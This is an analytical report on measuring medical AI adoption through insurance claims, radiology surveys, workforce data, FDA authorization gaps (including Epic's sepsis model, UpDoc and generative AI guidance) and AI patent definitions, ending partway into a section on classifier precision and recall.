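American doctors bill insurers with Current Procedural Terminology (CPT) codes, a standard set for medical procedures that the American Medical Association (AMA) maintains. For example, when a patient with chest pain has a CT scan of the heart, the hospital may send the images to HeartFlow, a company whose software builds a 3D model of the arteries and calculates how well blood flows through them. The hospital puts the code for this analysis on a claim, which the insurer pays or denies.

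An insurance claim records the use of an AI device only if the American Medical Association (AMA) has created a code for it. A new procedure usually starts with a temporary Category III code, which lets the AMA track use but does not guarantee payment (*Human-centered AI in healthcare teams*). *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) explains that the AMA reviews such a code after five years and can replace it with a permanent Category I code. Getting the first code can also take years. The FDA authorized LumineticsCore, which detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor, in April 2018, but its code did not take effect until January 2021.

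Most AI devices have no CPT billing code of their own and probably never will. Eric Rubin, who advises the AMA on codes on behalf of the American College of Radiology (ACR), explained why at a 2025 conference, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology dominates FDA-cleared AI, but reimbursement lags far behind* (2025). CPT codes describe distinct procedures, and insurers already pay radiologists to look for fractures and lung nodules when they read a scan. A separate code for software that finds the same things could mean paying twice. The article attributes the shortage of codes mainly to a lack of clinical studies, but for a fracture detector even an excellent trial might not overcome Rubin's objection. At the end of 2025, radiology had one permanent code for newer AI and a second due on 1 January 2026, both for heart scans.

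A hospital could run fracture-detection software on every X-ray without filing an insurance claim for it. Kaustav Shah, a physician who studies how health systems adopt technology, told Penn LDI, a health policy institute, that the lack of billing codes makes everyday use difficult to track.

### What insurance claims show

Wu and colleagues searched 11 billion claims from January 2018 to June 2023 for codes that apply only to AI. They found 16 procedures with such codes, at a time when the FDA had authorized more than 500 AI devices. Only two procedures had more than 10,000 claims, and together they made up 90% of the 91,510 AI claims. Assessment of coronary artery disease, with products such as HeartFlow's, had 67,306, and screening for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, had 15,097. Six procedures had fewer than five claims each, including two with none.

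The totals are low partly because the codes were new, with a median age of about one year. The database also covers mostly privately insured people under 65, and only about 40% of all US claims. Scaling up the totals in proportion to all US claims gives roughly 230,000 uses in almost five and a half years, though the true number could be higher because older people have more heart disease. A bigger gap is that Wu and colleagues left out codes that doctors also use for products without AI, including those for mammography software. They acknowledge that this underrepresents radiology.

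Claims to Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, record some of the use of cleared devices. *Artificial Intelligence in Medicare* (Zink, Boone and colleagues, 2024) counted traditional Medicare claims for the type of blood-flow analysis that HeartFlow sells. Claims rose from 1,083 in 2018 to 12,363 in 2022. The hospitals that billed for it tended to be larger and more profitable than those that did not.

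Another study covered all the AI software services that radiologists billed to Medicare from 2018 to 2023. Morton reports in *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims* that radiologists submitted 83,392 services. Medicare accepted 39,535 and paid $8 million for them. It denied the other 43,857, which would have brought in another $16.4 million. Blood-flow analysis made up 91% of the accepted services.

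The one-third in the headline is a share of the money. By number of services, Medicare accepted 47%. Most of the denials came in 2023, when submissions jumped to 53,586. Subtracting the 2018 and 2023 figures from the totals shows that Medicare accepted about 78% of services in 2019–2022 but only 32% in 2023. (The article's counts imply that Medicare denied 68% in 2023. The 52.6% it gives for that year is the share denied over the whole period.) The researchers could not see the reasons for the denials. Radiologists may have begun billing for newer services before Medicare had decided whether to cover them.

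A denied claim is still evidence of use, because it normally means someone ran the software and asked for payment. Counting only paid claims gives 17,014 uses by radiologists in 2023, less than a third of the number submitted. Counting every submission could overstate use if radiologists resubmitted claims that Medicare had denied.

Use was also rare among privately insured adults. *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, July 2026) found 14,133 uses of AI software for 8,272 patients between 2018 and 2023. The database had about 16 million eligible patients, so roughly one in 1,900 had a recorded use. Yearly uses rose from 335 to 6,939 over the period, and blood-flow analysis made up 75% of the total. The study left out software that hospitals install on their own systems and AI built into scanners.

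More recent data come from Serif Health, a company that sells information on healthcare prices. Pajerowski (2026), in *AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, tracked 21 groups of AI procedures in a national sample of claims. The number of patients who received at least one of them rose from 6,300 in January 2024 to almost 17,000 in December 2025. The number of providers billing for them grew much less, from 827 a month to a peak of 1,161. Patients per provider therefore rose from about 8 a month to about 15 or more, so most of the growth came from heavier use by each provider.

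Over those two years, the number of patients in Pajerowski's sample grew 2.7-fold, while the FDA's list grew by 66%. Some of the difference may come from new billing codes, such as one for heart ultrasound that the AMA added in 2025. Even so, a forecaster who estimated this kind of use from the FDA count would have overestimated its level and underestimated its growth.

### Surveys of hospitals and radiologists

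Surveys can capture AI use that isn't billed. An early US survey, run by the ACR in spring 2020, found that about a third of respondents used AI in clinical practice, according to AuntMinnie's *What's keeping radiologists from adopting AI?*. In Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025), 44% of 491 hospital leaders, radiologists and other staff reported clinical use of AI imaging tools. That survey ran in mid-2022, so its results are older than the page's date suggests.

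The Dutch survey series is the best early one because it names the products. *Clinical use of artificial intelligence products for radiology in the Netherlands* (van Leeuwen, de Rooij and colleagues, 2023) reports surveys of the country's 69 hospital organizations, conducted each spring from 2020 to 2022.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizations that replied | 43 | 36 | 33 |
| Radiology departments using AI | 14 | 19 | 23 |
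| Share of those that replied | 33% | 53% | 70% |
| Share of all 69 organizations | 20% | 28% | 33% |
| Different products in use | 7 | 18 | 34 |
| Installations in total | 19 | 38 | 68 |

The 70% for 2022 is probably too high as a national figure, because hospitals without AI tended to stop replying after the first year. The 33% is a minimum, because every hospital that did not reply is counted as a non-user.

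The series also allows a rare direct comparison between a list of products and their use. In 2022 a public register listed 202 radiology AI products with the European CE mark, and Dutch respondents used 34 of them, or 17%. Hospitals that did not reply, or hospitals in other countries, may have used some of the others. But the Netherlands is a rich country with several AI vendors, so it was a favorable market for these products.

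Recent surveys give higher figures in some specialties. *Current State of Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Implementation in Neuroradiology Departments* (Wintermark, Allen and colleagues, 2026) found that 81% of the US departments surveyed used AI, mostly for stroke. AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice* reports a 2026 survey in which 47% of 215 breast radiologists had adopted AI for detecting cancer. For radiologists as a whole, Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) puts routine use in the United States at around 30% in 2025. This is no higher than the 2020 figure, but the 2020 figure counted any current use, not just routine use.

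Broader surveys provide little evidence about how much cleared devices are used. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026) reports that 75% of 120 US health systems used at least one AI application, up from 59% in 2025. Those applications include software the FDA doesn't regulate, such as programs that write up doctors' notes.

The AMA's survey of doctors has the same broad scope, and the AMA's press release overstated the result. The release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), states that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices, more than double the 38% of 2023. In the full results, the AMA's *Physician AI Sentiment Report* (2026), that 81% consists of 72% who had at least one use for AI and 9% who were uncertain which AI uses their practice offered. Use therefore rose from 38% to 72%,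 slightly less than double.

### Owning a product, running it and relying on it

A hospital can own an AI product without switching it on, or run it on every relevant scan while its radiologists ignore the results. Most surveys record only whether a department has or uses AI, so a "yes" can mean either case.

Surveys of adoption can give high figures even when AI is used on few scans, because a hospital counts as a user however little it uses the software. For example, a hospital that read 200,000 scans a year and ran stroke software on 4,000 of them would count as a user, though AI would process only 2% of its scans. If half of the results arrived too late for the radiologist to use, AI could inform only 1% of the readings. Harrison.ai's estimate that AI assists with around 1% of American radiology tasks is therefore compatible with 81% of neuroradiology departments having AI.

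AI results often arrive late. In the RSNA's 2025 conference bulletin, Antonopoulos describes a study of nearly 400,000 scans that a network of 20 Swiss imaging centers had processed with AI since 2021. Although 91% of the network's radiologists had used AI tools, only one in five AI results was available before the radiologist reported on the scan. A later result can still reveal a missed finding, but it can't speed up the first reading.

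The Swiss study also found that with AI, reports were ready 16% sooner for knee MRI and 33% sooner for X-rays of injuries. Because so many results arrived late, it is unclear how much of this gain came from the AI. Satisfaction also varied widely by product, which a yes-or-no survey of adoption would not show. On a scale from −100 to +100, radiologists scored software that estimates a child's bone age at +87 and software for MRI scans of the spine at −55.

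Some hospitals stop using AI products they have bought. In the Dutch survey for 2022, six departments had stopped using a total of seven products, for reasons including lack of budget and disappointing experience.

The people who choose the software are often not the ones who use it. SIIM (2026), a society for imaging informatics, helped survey 93 American imaging directors and administrators in autumn 2025, and 79% named imaging directors as the main champions of AI purchases. The respondents may have exaggerated their own role, but a purchase they initiated does not show that radiologists wanted the product.

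In the survey of breast radiologists, AI users also reported smaller benefits than non-users expected. Among non-users, 59% expected AI to reduce recalls (calling women back for more tests), but only 35% of users reported a reduction. For biopsies, the figures were 36% and 9%. Non-users may have been too optimistic, or users may have missed a gradual change, since the survey recorded impressions rather than actual recall rates.

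Heavy use doesn't guarantee benefit either. American insurers began paying for an older generation of mammography software in the early 2000s, and van Leeuwen and colleagues believe this is why mammography was the most common use of AI in the ACR's 2020 survey. Early studies suggested that such software could improve detection by up to 20%, but Wu and colleagues note that later research found no tangible benefit to women.

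### What happened to radiologists' jobs

Radiology accounts for about three-quarters of the entries on the FDA's list, so it is the best test of whether growth in the number of devices predicts less need for workers. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon do their work better.

AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* reports that the number of US radiology residency positions rose from 1,090 in 2010 to 1,449 in 2025. The number of practicing radiologists rose from 34,328 in 2010 to 38,306 in 2022, or from 11.1 to 11.5 per 100,000 people. According to an ACR overview, the number of practicing radiologists rose 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. The FDA's list of AI devices grew from 36 entries at the end of 2014 to 863 at the end of 2023. Someone in 2016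 who knew exactly how long the list would become, and treated its length as a measure of automation, would have wrongly predicted a fall in radiologist employment.

It is less clear whether there is a serious shortage of radiologists. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, contrasts the prediction with a shortfall of 600 imaging technicians in the San Francisco Bay Area, but technicians operate the scanners and do not interpret the images. Rad365's *The Radiologist Shortage, By the Numbers* cites more than 1,400 open positions for radiologists on the ACR's job board. *Explore Radiology Jobs Nationwide*, from the recruitment site PracticeSeeker, gives a figure of 37,150 active radiologists in the country, so the openings are equivalent to about 4% of that number. Rad365 sells outsourced scan readings and benefits if hospitals believe they are short of staff.

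Radiology Business' *Best of the Week* (2026) describes a June 2026 analysis by RadBoard, which tracks radiology job advertisements. RadBoard found that the radiologist shortage was real but smaller and more local than people believed. According to RT Medical, employers filled about 25% of openings in under a week, and only 2.3% took 61 to 90 days. But advertisements more than two months old made up 68% of those open in Nebraska and 14% even in New York. Part of this contrast comes from counting the jobs open at one moment. A monthly count includes a job that stays open for a year every time but usually misses one that closes within a week.

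PracticeSeeker quotes the US Bureau of Labor Statistics for an average radiologist salary of $353,960 and projected job growth of 4% through 2034. These figures are consistent with steady demand, but without earlier salary figures, they can't show whether AI has held pay down. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist job listing analysis reveals employer patterns*, 82.4% of RadBoard's listings did not mention AI.

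The number of scans has grown faster than the number of radiologists, so workload has risen. The ACR overview also reports that the share of radiologists leaving the workforce each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022. AuntMinnie's *Attrition isn't to blame for radiologist shortage in U.S* describes a study of 2019–2024 that found lower attrition in radiology than among other healthcare providers. Both findings can be true, because radiology's attrition rate could have doubled and still be lower than that of other providers. The ACR's research institute projects that the workforce will grow by about 21% by 2055, and imaging by 17% to 25% depending on the type of scan, so it expects the shortage to stay about the same.

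*Radiologist shortage myth or reality (2026)*, a paper on a debate at a European radiology congress, concludes that pressure on the workforce is real but varies between countries.

### Why radiologists are still in demand

Most cleared products do only a small part of a radiologist's job. A program that flags strokes does not look for tumors on the same scan, so the radiologist still has to read the whole scan and check the alert too. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's center for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage programs can slow radiologists down because someone has to work out which alerts are false. A Michigan radiologist quoted by Issue Number One is optimistic about AI in general but says it adds work and decisions to every day.

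Survey results support this explanation. The neuroradiology departments in Wintermark's study reported a minimal effect on workload, even though 81% of them used AI. The European Society of Radiology (ESR) asked its members in an older survey about software that reorders the list of scans by urgency. Only 23% of respondents found it very helpful in reducing workload, 62% found it moderately helpful, and 14% not helpful at all.

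Another explanation is that good software exists but hospitals don't buy it. Breast radiologists and the administrators in the SIIM survey named cost as a barrier more often than any other. The ACR has told the US health department that clinicians have little incentive to use AI if they can't be paid for it, according to Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology urges HHS to address ‘unsustainable’ AI payment policy*. The ACR represents the people who would receive the money, but the claims data fit its argument, since recorded use is concentrated in a heart test that Medicare priced at about $930. But cost can't be the whole explanation, because departments that already have AI also report little relief.

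AI may also have saved some work while demand for scans grew faster. A simple formula helps to judge the size of this effect:

share of labor saved = share of work done with AI × share of time saved on that work

If AI assists with 1% of radiologists' work and cuts the time by a third, it saves about 0.3% of their labor, or the work of around 120 radiologists nationwide. A third is a high estimate, because the Swiss figure of 33% measures how soon a report is ready, which includes waiting time. If AI assisted with 30% of the work, with the same time saving per task, it would save 10% of their labor. The number of radiologists grew by more than that from 2014 to 2023, so employment could have risen despite a substantial gain in productivity.

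Rules and working practices further limit how much work these devices save. The FDA clears many imaging products as aids to a physician, so a hospital can't simply replace the physician with one. Most American clinics also can't reduce reading work the way the MASAI trial did, because they already use only one reader per mammogram.

The narrow scope of the products and the growth in imaging probably explain most of the outcome so far, while cost and poor integration have slowed AI's spread. These obstacles may not be permanent. WKNO FM's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026) reports on new "AI-native" practices that claim to make radiologists more efficient and, in some cases, to improve diagnosis. AI that could draft a full report on most types of scan would affect far more of the work than a program that looks for one finding. Doctors who begin radiology training in 2026 will not finish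 until the early 2030s, so the job market of the past decade is a weak guide to the one they will enter.

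## Medical AI that the count misses or records late

Some of the most widely used medical AI in the United States has never gone through FDA review, so it isn't on the agency's list. Other products are listed, but only years after the technique behind them became available.

### Software that needs no authorization

The FDA can regulate software only if it meets the legal definition of a device, and Congress narrowed that definition in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the act excluded software for a health facility's administrative work, for encouraging a healthy lifestyle, for keeping electronic patient records, and for storing or displaying certain data. Developers generally treat AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from a recording of the visit, as excluded software.

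The act also excluded some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps a health professional choose a diagnosis or treatment. Two law firms' summaries, Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), go through the criteria. To qualify, the software must:

- not analyze medical images, or signals from laboratory tests and monitoring equipment
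- display or analyze medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline
- support or give recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment
- let the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software

The first criterion helps explain why radiology has 76% of the entries on the FDA's list. Programs that suggest a diagnosis from the text of a patient's record can often use the exclusion, but programs that find tumors on scans can't, however well they explain their answers. The list would therefore overstate radiology's share of medical AI even if every specialty used AI equally.

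Hospitals also build their own AI tools. The 510(k) rules apply to companies that put a device into commercial distribution, and a hospital that runs its own model on its own patients usually doesn't sell it or file a 510(k). In 2018, for example, Duke University Hospital introduced its own program for predicting sepsis.

Finally, the FDA can use enforcement discretion, which means choosing not to enforce its requirements for a product that is legally a device. Under FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, selected US manufacturers can supply a device to patients in a new Medicare payment program before the agency has authorized it for that use. In July 2026, the FDA named the first participant, the glucose monitor company Dexcom, whose program gives patients "AI insights" about their metabolism and diet. The pilot has room for only about ten manufacturers in each of four areas of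 care. The FDA expects participants to apply for authorization eventually, so their devices should enter the count, though perhaps late.

### How the 2026 guidance moved the boundary

On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on decision support. The 2022 version had drawn criticism for adding conditions that arguably had no basis in the law, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Under that version, software that gave a doctor one recommendation instead of several options counted as a device. The FDA now intends not to enforce its requirements for such software if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. Arnold & Porter notes that the agency does not define the term, so companies must judge for themselves.

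Some uses of large language models also benefit from the updated FDA guidance. Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* quotes Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, who identified two uses for which the FDA had reversed its 2022 position.

The FDA also revised its policy on general wellness products. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that the agency will not focus its oversight on certain products that measure things like blood glucose. Makers of wellness software can say it helps people stay healthy, as long as they don't mention specific diseases.

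Such changes can lower the count while use rises. Suppose, for example, that ten companies a year win clearance for software that gives doctors a single recommendation, and each signs up 20 hospitals. The FDA then stops requiring clearance for it, and the next year 25 companies launch such software, again with 20 hospitals each. New installations rise from 200 to 500 a year, while new entries on the list fall from ten to zero.

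There is no clear sign of this in the actual counts so far. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counted 86 authorizations in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 91 a year earlier. The new guidance probably explains little of this small drop, because most entries are products that analyze or produce images and so don't qualify for the exclusion. The guidance is more likely to keep future text-based products off the list than to reduce the number of radiology clearances.

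### The Epic sepsis model and Watson for Oncology

Epic, the largest American seller of electronic health records, offers hospitals a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model calculates a risk score from data in the patient's record and can alert staff when the score is high. Epic sold it without FDA authorization, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Wong and colleagues independently tested Epic's sepsis model at the University of Michigan's hospitals and published the results in 2021 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. Of the 38,455 hospital stays they examined, 2,552 involved sepsis. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, although it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. About 12% of the patients with alerts had sepsis. The model's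 AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The test covered one health system, and Epic has since revised the model, so these figures may not describe the version that hospitals use now.

In 2024, the FDA authorized a different sepsis product, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, through the De Novo pathway. A count of authorizations therefore includes this newer product but omits the model that was already in hundreds of hospitals.

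It is unclear whether a program like Epic's needs authorization today. According to the National Law Review, FDA guidance no longer lists "time-critical decision making" among the features that make software a device, which would seem to make sepsis alerts less likely to need authorization. But Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* describes an example in the same guidance where software that estimates a patient's future heart risk from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and lab results can be excluded from the device definition, while software that predicts an imminent event is a regulated device. A sepsis alert is closer to the second kind. To be excluded, the program would also have to let hospital staff review the reasons for each alert, which is difficult with a proprietary score.

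IBM's Watson for Oncology, developed with specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, suggested cancer treatments to doctors based on a patient's record and provided supporting literature. Some published papers describe it as FDA-approved, but it has no known FDA authorization. The confusion may come from IBM's 2015 purchase of Merge Healthcare, which sold FDA-cleared imaging software. In 2018, the news organization STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described some of Watson's recommendations as unsafe and incorrect.

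Both cases give reason not to assume that software missing from the list is better than software on it. They show that the count leaves out some deployed software, but they add little evidence of capability.

### Chatbots, medical search tools and AI scribes

General-purpose chatbots are probably the most widely used medical AI. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people worldwide asked ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. That month it launched ChatGPT Health, a version for health questions. The company says this version "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment", according to a STAT newsletter reposted as *Breaking News* (2026). The disclaimer matters legally because whether a product counts as a device depends on its intended use. The exclusion for decision support would not apply to a chatbot for patients, since it covers only software for health professionals.

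The gap between use and authorization is widest in mental health, where the FDA has not authorized any AI device and its list therefore misses all use of AI. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* cites OpenAI's disclosure that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide, and a *Harvard Business Review* ranking in which "therapy/companionship" was the top use of generative AI in 2025.

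OpenEvidence, a chatbot-like search engine for medical literature, said in 2025 that more than 40% of US physicians used it daily. The company's own figure may well be too high, but the AMA's survey, in which 72% of physicians used AI for at least one purpose, also suggests that such tools have spread widely.

AI scribes have better usage data because each use corresponds to a patient visit. Tierney and colleagues reported in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (2025) that 7,260 physicians at the Permanente Medical Group in California used scribes for about 2.5 million visits in 63 weeks. That is more than ten times the number of AI device uses that insurance claims suggest for the whole country, which is roughly 230,000 over almost five and a half years. However, claims miss most radiology software.

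### Whether any authorized device uses a large language model

In November 2025, Bergman, Patel and Shah stated in *Characterizing industry payments for FDA-approved AI medical devices* that the FDA had not authorized any device that uses generative AI or a large language model. The FDA cleared a likely counterexample six weeks later. Mesko made the same claim as the paper in September 2026, after the Congressional Research Service had come to a similar but more cautious conclusion in June.

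On 25 June 2026, the company UpDoc announced FDA clearance for its app of the same name, which is for adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin. The company called it the first medical software with "patient-facing large language models" (UpDoc, 2026).

A doctor first sets a treatment plan in UpDoc, including the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood glucose and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken by typing or talking to the app. A separate part of the software calculates the next dose from the doctor's rule. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

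The dose calculation is deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same dose. The language model handles the conversation and does not choose the treatment. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) argues that this separation is probably why the FDA accepted a 510(k) instead of requiring a De Novo request. The predicate was d-Nav, an insulin calculator with no conversational features. The main remaining risk is that the language model misinterprets or misrecords a fact, such as a glucose reading, and passes the error to the calculator.

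The evidence that UpDoc contains a language model comes from the company. The FDA's clearance letter and the attached summary mention "voice or chat interfaces" but not AI, and the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* doesn't mention AI either. On the day of the company's announcement, Innolitics could not tell whether it referred to this clearance or to a newer one the FDA had not yet published. Steptoe and IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* (2026) both take the announcement to refer to this clearance, which seems right.

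So at least one authorized device very probably uses a large language model. Mesko could still be right about the list itself, because UpDoc is classified as "Calculator, Drug Dose" and the FDA's search for AI terms could easily have missed it. The FDA has said that it will explore ways to tag devices that use foundation models, the broad class of large, adaptable models that includes language models, but this would help only if companies disclose that they use them.

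Whether the FDA has authorized any generative AI device also depends on the definition of generative AI. IntuitionLabs describes a 2026 clearance for an Aidoc triage product that uses a foundation model, but such a model can flag findings on scans without generating any text. In March 2026 the FDA gave a "breakthrough" designation to RecovryAI's generative AI app for patients. The designation gives a company closer contact with the agency during development and review, but it isn't an authorization.

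The FDA's documents report no clinical testing of UpDoc, so an audit would class it with the devices that had no clinical study. But its founders had led a randomized trial of an earlier, voice-based system at Stanford. DHInsights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) reports that patients in that trial who used the system reached their best insulin dose sooner and controlled their blood sugar better than patients who received standard care. The trial ended in December 2022, before the company existed, so the results may not apply to a version with a modern language model.

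### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA says the paper is a request for comments, not guidance, and proposes no change of policy. The agency left open whether it would need new legal powers for the approaches the paper discusses.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions on five subjects: assessing risk, testing a device's competency before sale, monitoring it afterward, agentic AI, and "device master files" for foundation models. A master file lets a supplier give the FDA confidential information that other companies can refer to in their own applications. In principle, a firm such as OpenAI could describe its model once, and many device makers could rely on that description.

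The risk assessment would depend partly on how independently the software acts. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a scale that rises from information that doesn't direct anyone to act, to information that does, to supervised action, and finally to fully autonomous action.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before it is sold, in exchange for more monitoring afterward, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). This change and master files would both make it easier to apply, so either could raise the number of entries without any improvement in the technology. Each entry would then be weaker evidence of capability.

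None of this will happen soon. The agency received more than 500 comments, which RAPS's *GenAI* describes as giving widely varied advice. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that a draft guidance on generative AI is among the FDA's top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. A draft is not binding, and the final version could take much longer.

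### How long a technique takes to reach the list

A new technique reaches the FDA's list only after a company has built and tested a product that uses it, applied for authorization and received it, and the agency has updated the list. We know the dates of most of these steps for UpDoc. When the company launched publicly in January 2024, the trade press reported that it used several language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.

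| Date | Event | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | – |
| January 2024 | UpDoc launches publicly | 10 months |
| 29 September 2025 | The FDA receives the application | 20 months |
| 23 December 2025 | The FDA clears the device | 85 days |
| 25 June 2026 | UpDoc announces the clearance | 6 months |

Clearance came about 33 months after GPT-4, and the FDA's review took only 8% of that time. Even with a same-day decision, the delay would have been about two and a half years. The review was faster than the 2025 median for cleared AI devices, which was 142 days according to IntuitionLabs.

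The company has not said publicly what it did in the 20 months between launch and application. It may have had to collect new data, or it may have been raising money. It did not need a new clinical trial for the FDA. A company that does need one could wait much longer, since the earlier Stanford trial ran for 20 months and its results appeared in a journal a year after it ended.

Cleared devices also wait to be added to the FDA's list. The newest entries in the September 2026 update had been cleared more than two months earlier, and a device cleared in October 2024 would have waited about nine months for the next update. Adding two to nine months to UpDoc's 33 months gives a delay of roughly three years from technique to listing, provided that the FDA's search identifies the product as AI.

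This estimate is rough because it comes from one new product by a small company. An established manufacturer that changes its own device can be much faster, as when Aidoc got a clearance in 26 days. But three years is plausible for a technique that is new to medicine, and AI now changes a great deal in that time. The entries from 2026 are therefore better evidence of what AI could do around 2023 than of what it can do now.

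### When the count is too low and when it is too high

The count understates capability most for recent AI that works with text and advises doctors. Such software may never need authorization, and if it does, it will appear in the count years late. The count is a better guide to software that analyzes medical images, since nearly all companies that sell it in the United States have to apply for authorization.

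The count also misses improvements that companies make under authorized plans for future changes. UpDoc's plan lets the company add carbohydrate counting, new types of insulin and a Spanish or Mandarin version without another clearance, as long as the dosing logic stays deterministic and the changes pass the agreed tests.

The count greatly understates how much medical AI is in use, because it omits chatbots, scribes and programs like Epic's. The devices it does include are not necessarily in regular use. Six months after its clearance, UpDoc was only beginning to deploy its app, at four health systems. Hygieia, the company behind d-Nav, filed for bankruptcy in 2024, but UpDoc could still use d-Nav's clearance as the predicate for its own.

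## What AI patent counts measure

AI patents come from every industry, while the FDA list covers only medical devices. Patents also record inventions early, often before anyone has built a product. Stanford HAI counted 131,121 AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, up from 3,866 in 2010. But totals vary several-fold with the definition of an AI patent, and even an exact total would be weak evidence of what AI systems can do.

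### From filing to grant

To get a patent, a company files an application that describes the invention and sets out claims, which define what others may not copy. Most patent offices publish the application about 18 months after the first filing. An examiner compares the claims with earlier patents and publications, and the office then grants or refuses the patent. In the United States, a grant commonly comes two years or more after filing.

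A patent applicant has to show that the invention is new, useful and not obvious to a skilled person in the field, and describe it well enough for such a person to make it work. The applicant doesn't have to build it, sell it or show that it beats existing methods. For example, Stanford HAI describes a 2022 US patent on a system that forecasts the path and severity of hazards and marks threatened infrastructure on a map. The grant shows that an examiner considered the claimed system new, but not how accurate the forecasts are or whether any emergency service uses them.

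A patent count can cover applications, published applications, grants or patent families. A family is a group of filings, often in several countries, for the same invention. One invention can therefore add one to a count of families and five to a count of applications.

Together, these delays mean that much of the latest patent data predates ChatGPT. The most recent year in the 2026 AI Index is 2024, and many of the patents granted that year were filed in 2022 or earlier. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents and trademarks, reported that the number of newly published patent families in generative AI grew more in 2024 and 2025 combined than over the preceding decade (Brachmann, 2026, *China Figures Prominently in WIPO Report Showing Generative AI Patent Activity Tripling*). Given the 18-month wait before publication, companies filed most of these between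 mid-2022 and mid-2024. Most of the surge is therefore a response to ChatGPT and could not have been used to predict it.

### How a patent comes to count as AI

Neither the US nor the Chinese patent office has an official category for AI patents, so researchers must decide which patents count. *Owning the Intelligence* (2025), a study of Europe's position in AI patenting, reviews their methods. Early studies used the technology codes that patent offices assign to each application, but new codes lag behind new technologies. Later studies searched the text for AI terms, which finds patents that use new vocabulary but also many that only mention AI. More recent studies train a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples to tell AI patents from others. Classifiers pick up more of a text's meaning, but they need many examples and their choices are hard to explain.

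Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring artificial intelligence*, applied four definitions to all US patents granted from 1990 to 2019.

| Definition | What makes a patent AI | Patents found | Growth in yearly grants, 2010–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | Terms such as "neural networks" or "robotics" in the text | 54,145 | 377% |
| Science | Citations to AI research papers | 178,004 | 91% |
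| WIPO | Keywords combined with technology codes | 158,652 | 302% |
| US patent office | A trained classifier | 595,047 | 107% |

About 3% of US patents in 2019 counted as AI under the narrowest of four definitions and about 17% under the broadest. AI patenting nearly quintupled in a decade under the keyword definition but didn't quite double under the science definition. Hötte and colleagues describe the science and patent-office series as slowing down and the other two as accelerating, so a forecaster could support either trend by choosing a different definition.

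Only 10,062 patents met all four definitions, or 1.4% of the roughly 732,000 that met at least one. That figure slightly overstates the disagreement, because the keyword set is so small that the overlap could not have exceeded 7.4% even if every patent in it had met the other three definitions. Still, given the sizes of the four sets, at least two-thirds of the patents must have met only one definition.

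Some of the differences are easy to explain. Drug manufacturers hold about 17% of the patents in the science set, compared with 1% in each of the others, presumably because drug patents cite a lot of research. The US patent office's definition includes "planning and control", which covers systems that generate plans to reach specified goals. Much of that has little to do with the neural networks people now associate with AI. None of these definitions is wrong, but they measure different things.

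### Precision, recall and the size of the count

Precision and recall measure how well a classifier works. Precision is the share of the patents it flags that are AI patents. Recall is the share of all AI patents that it flags. A classifier that flagged only one patent, correctly, would have perfect precision but very low recall.

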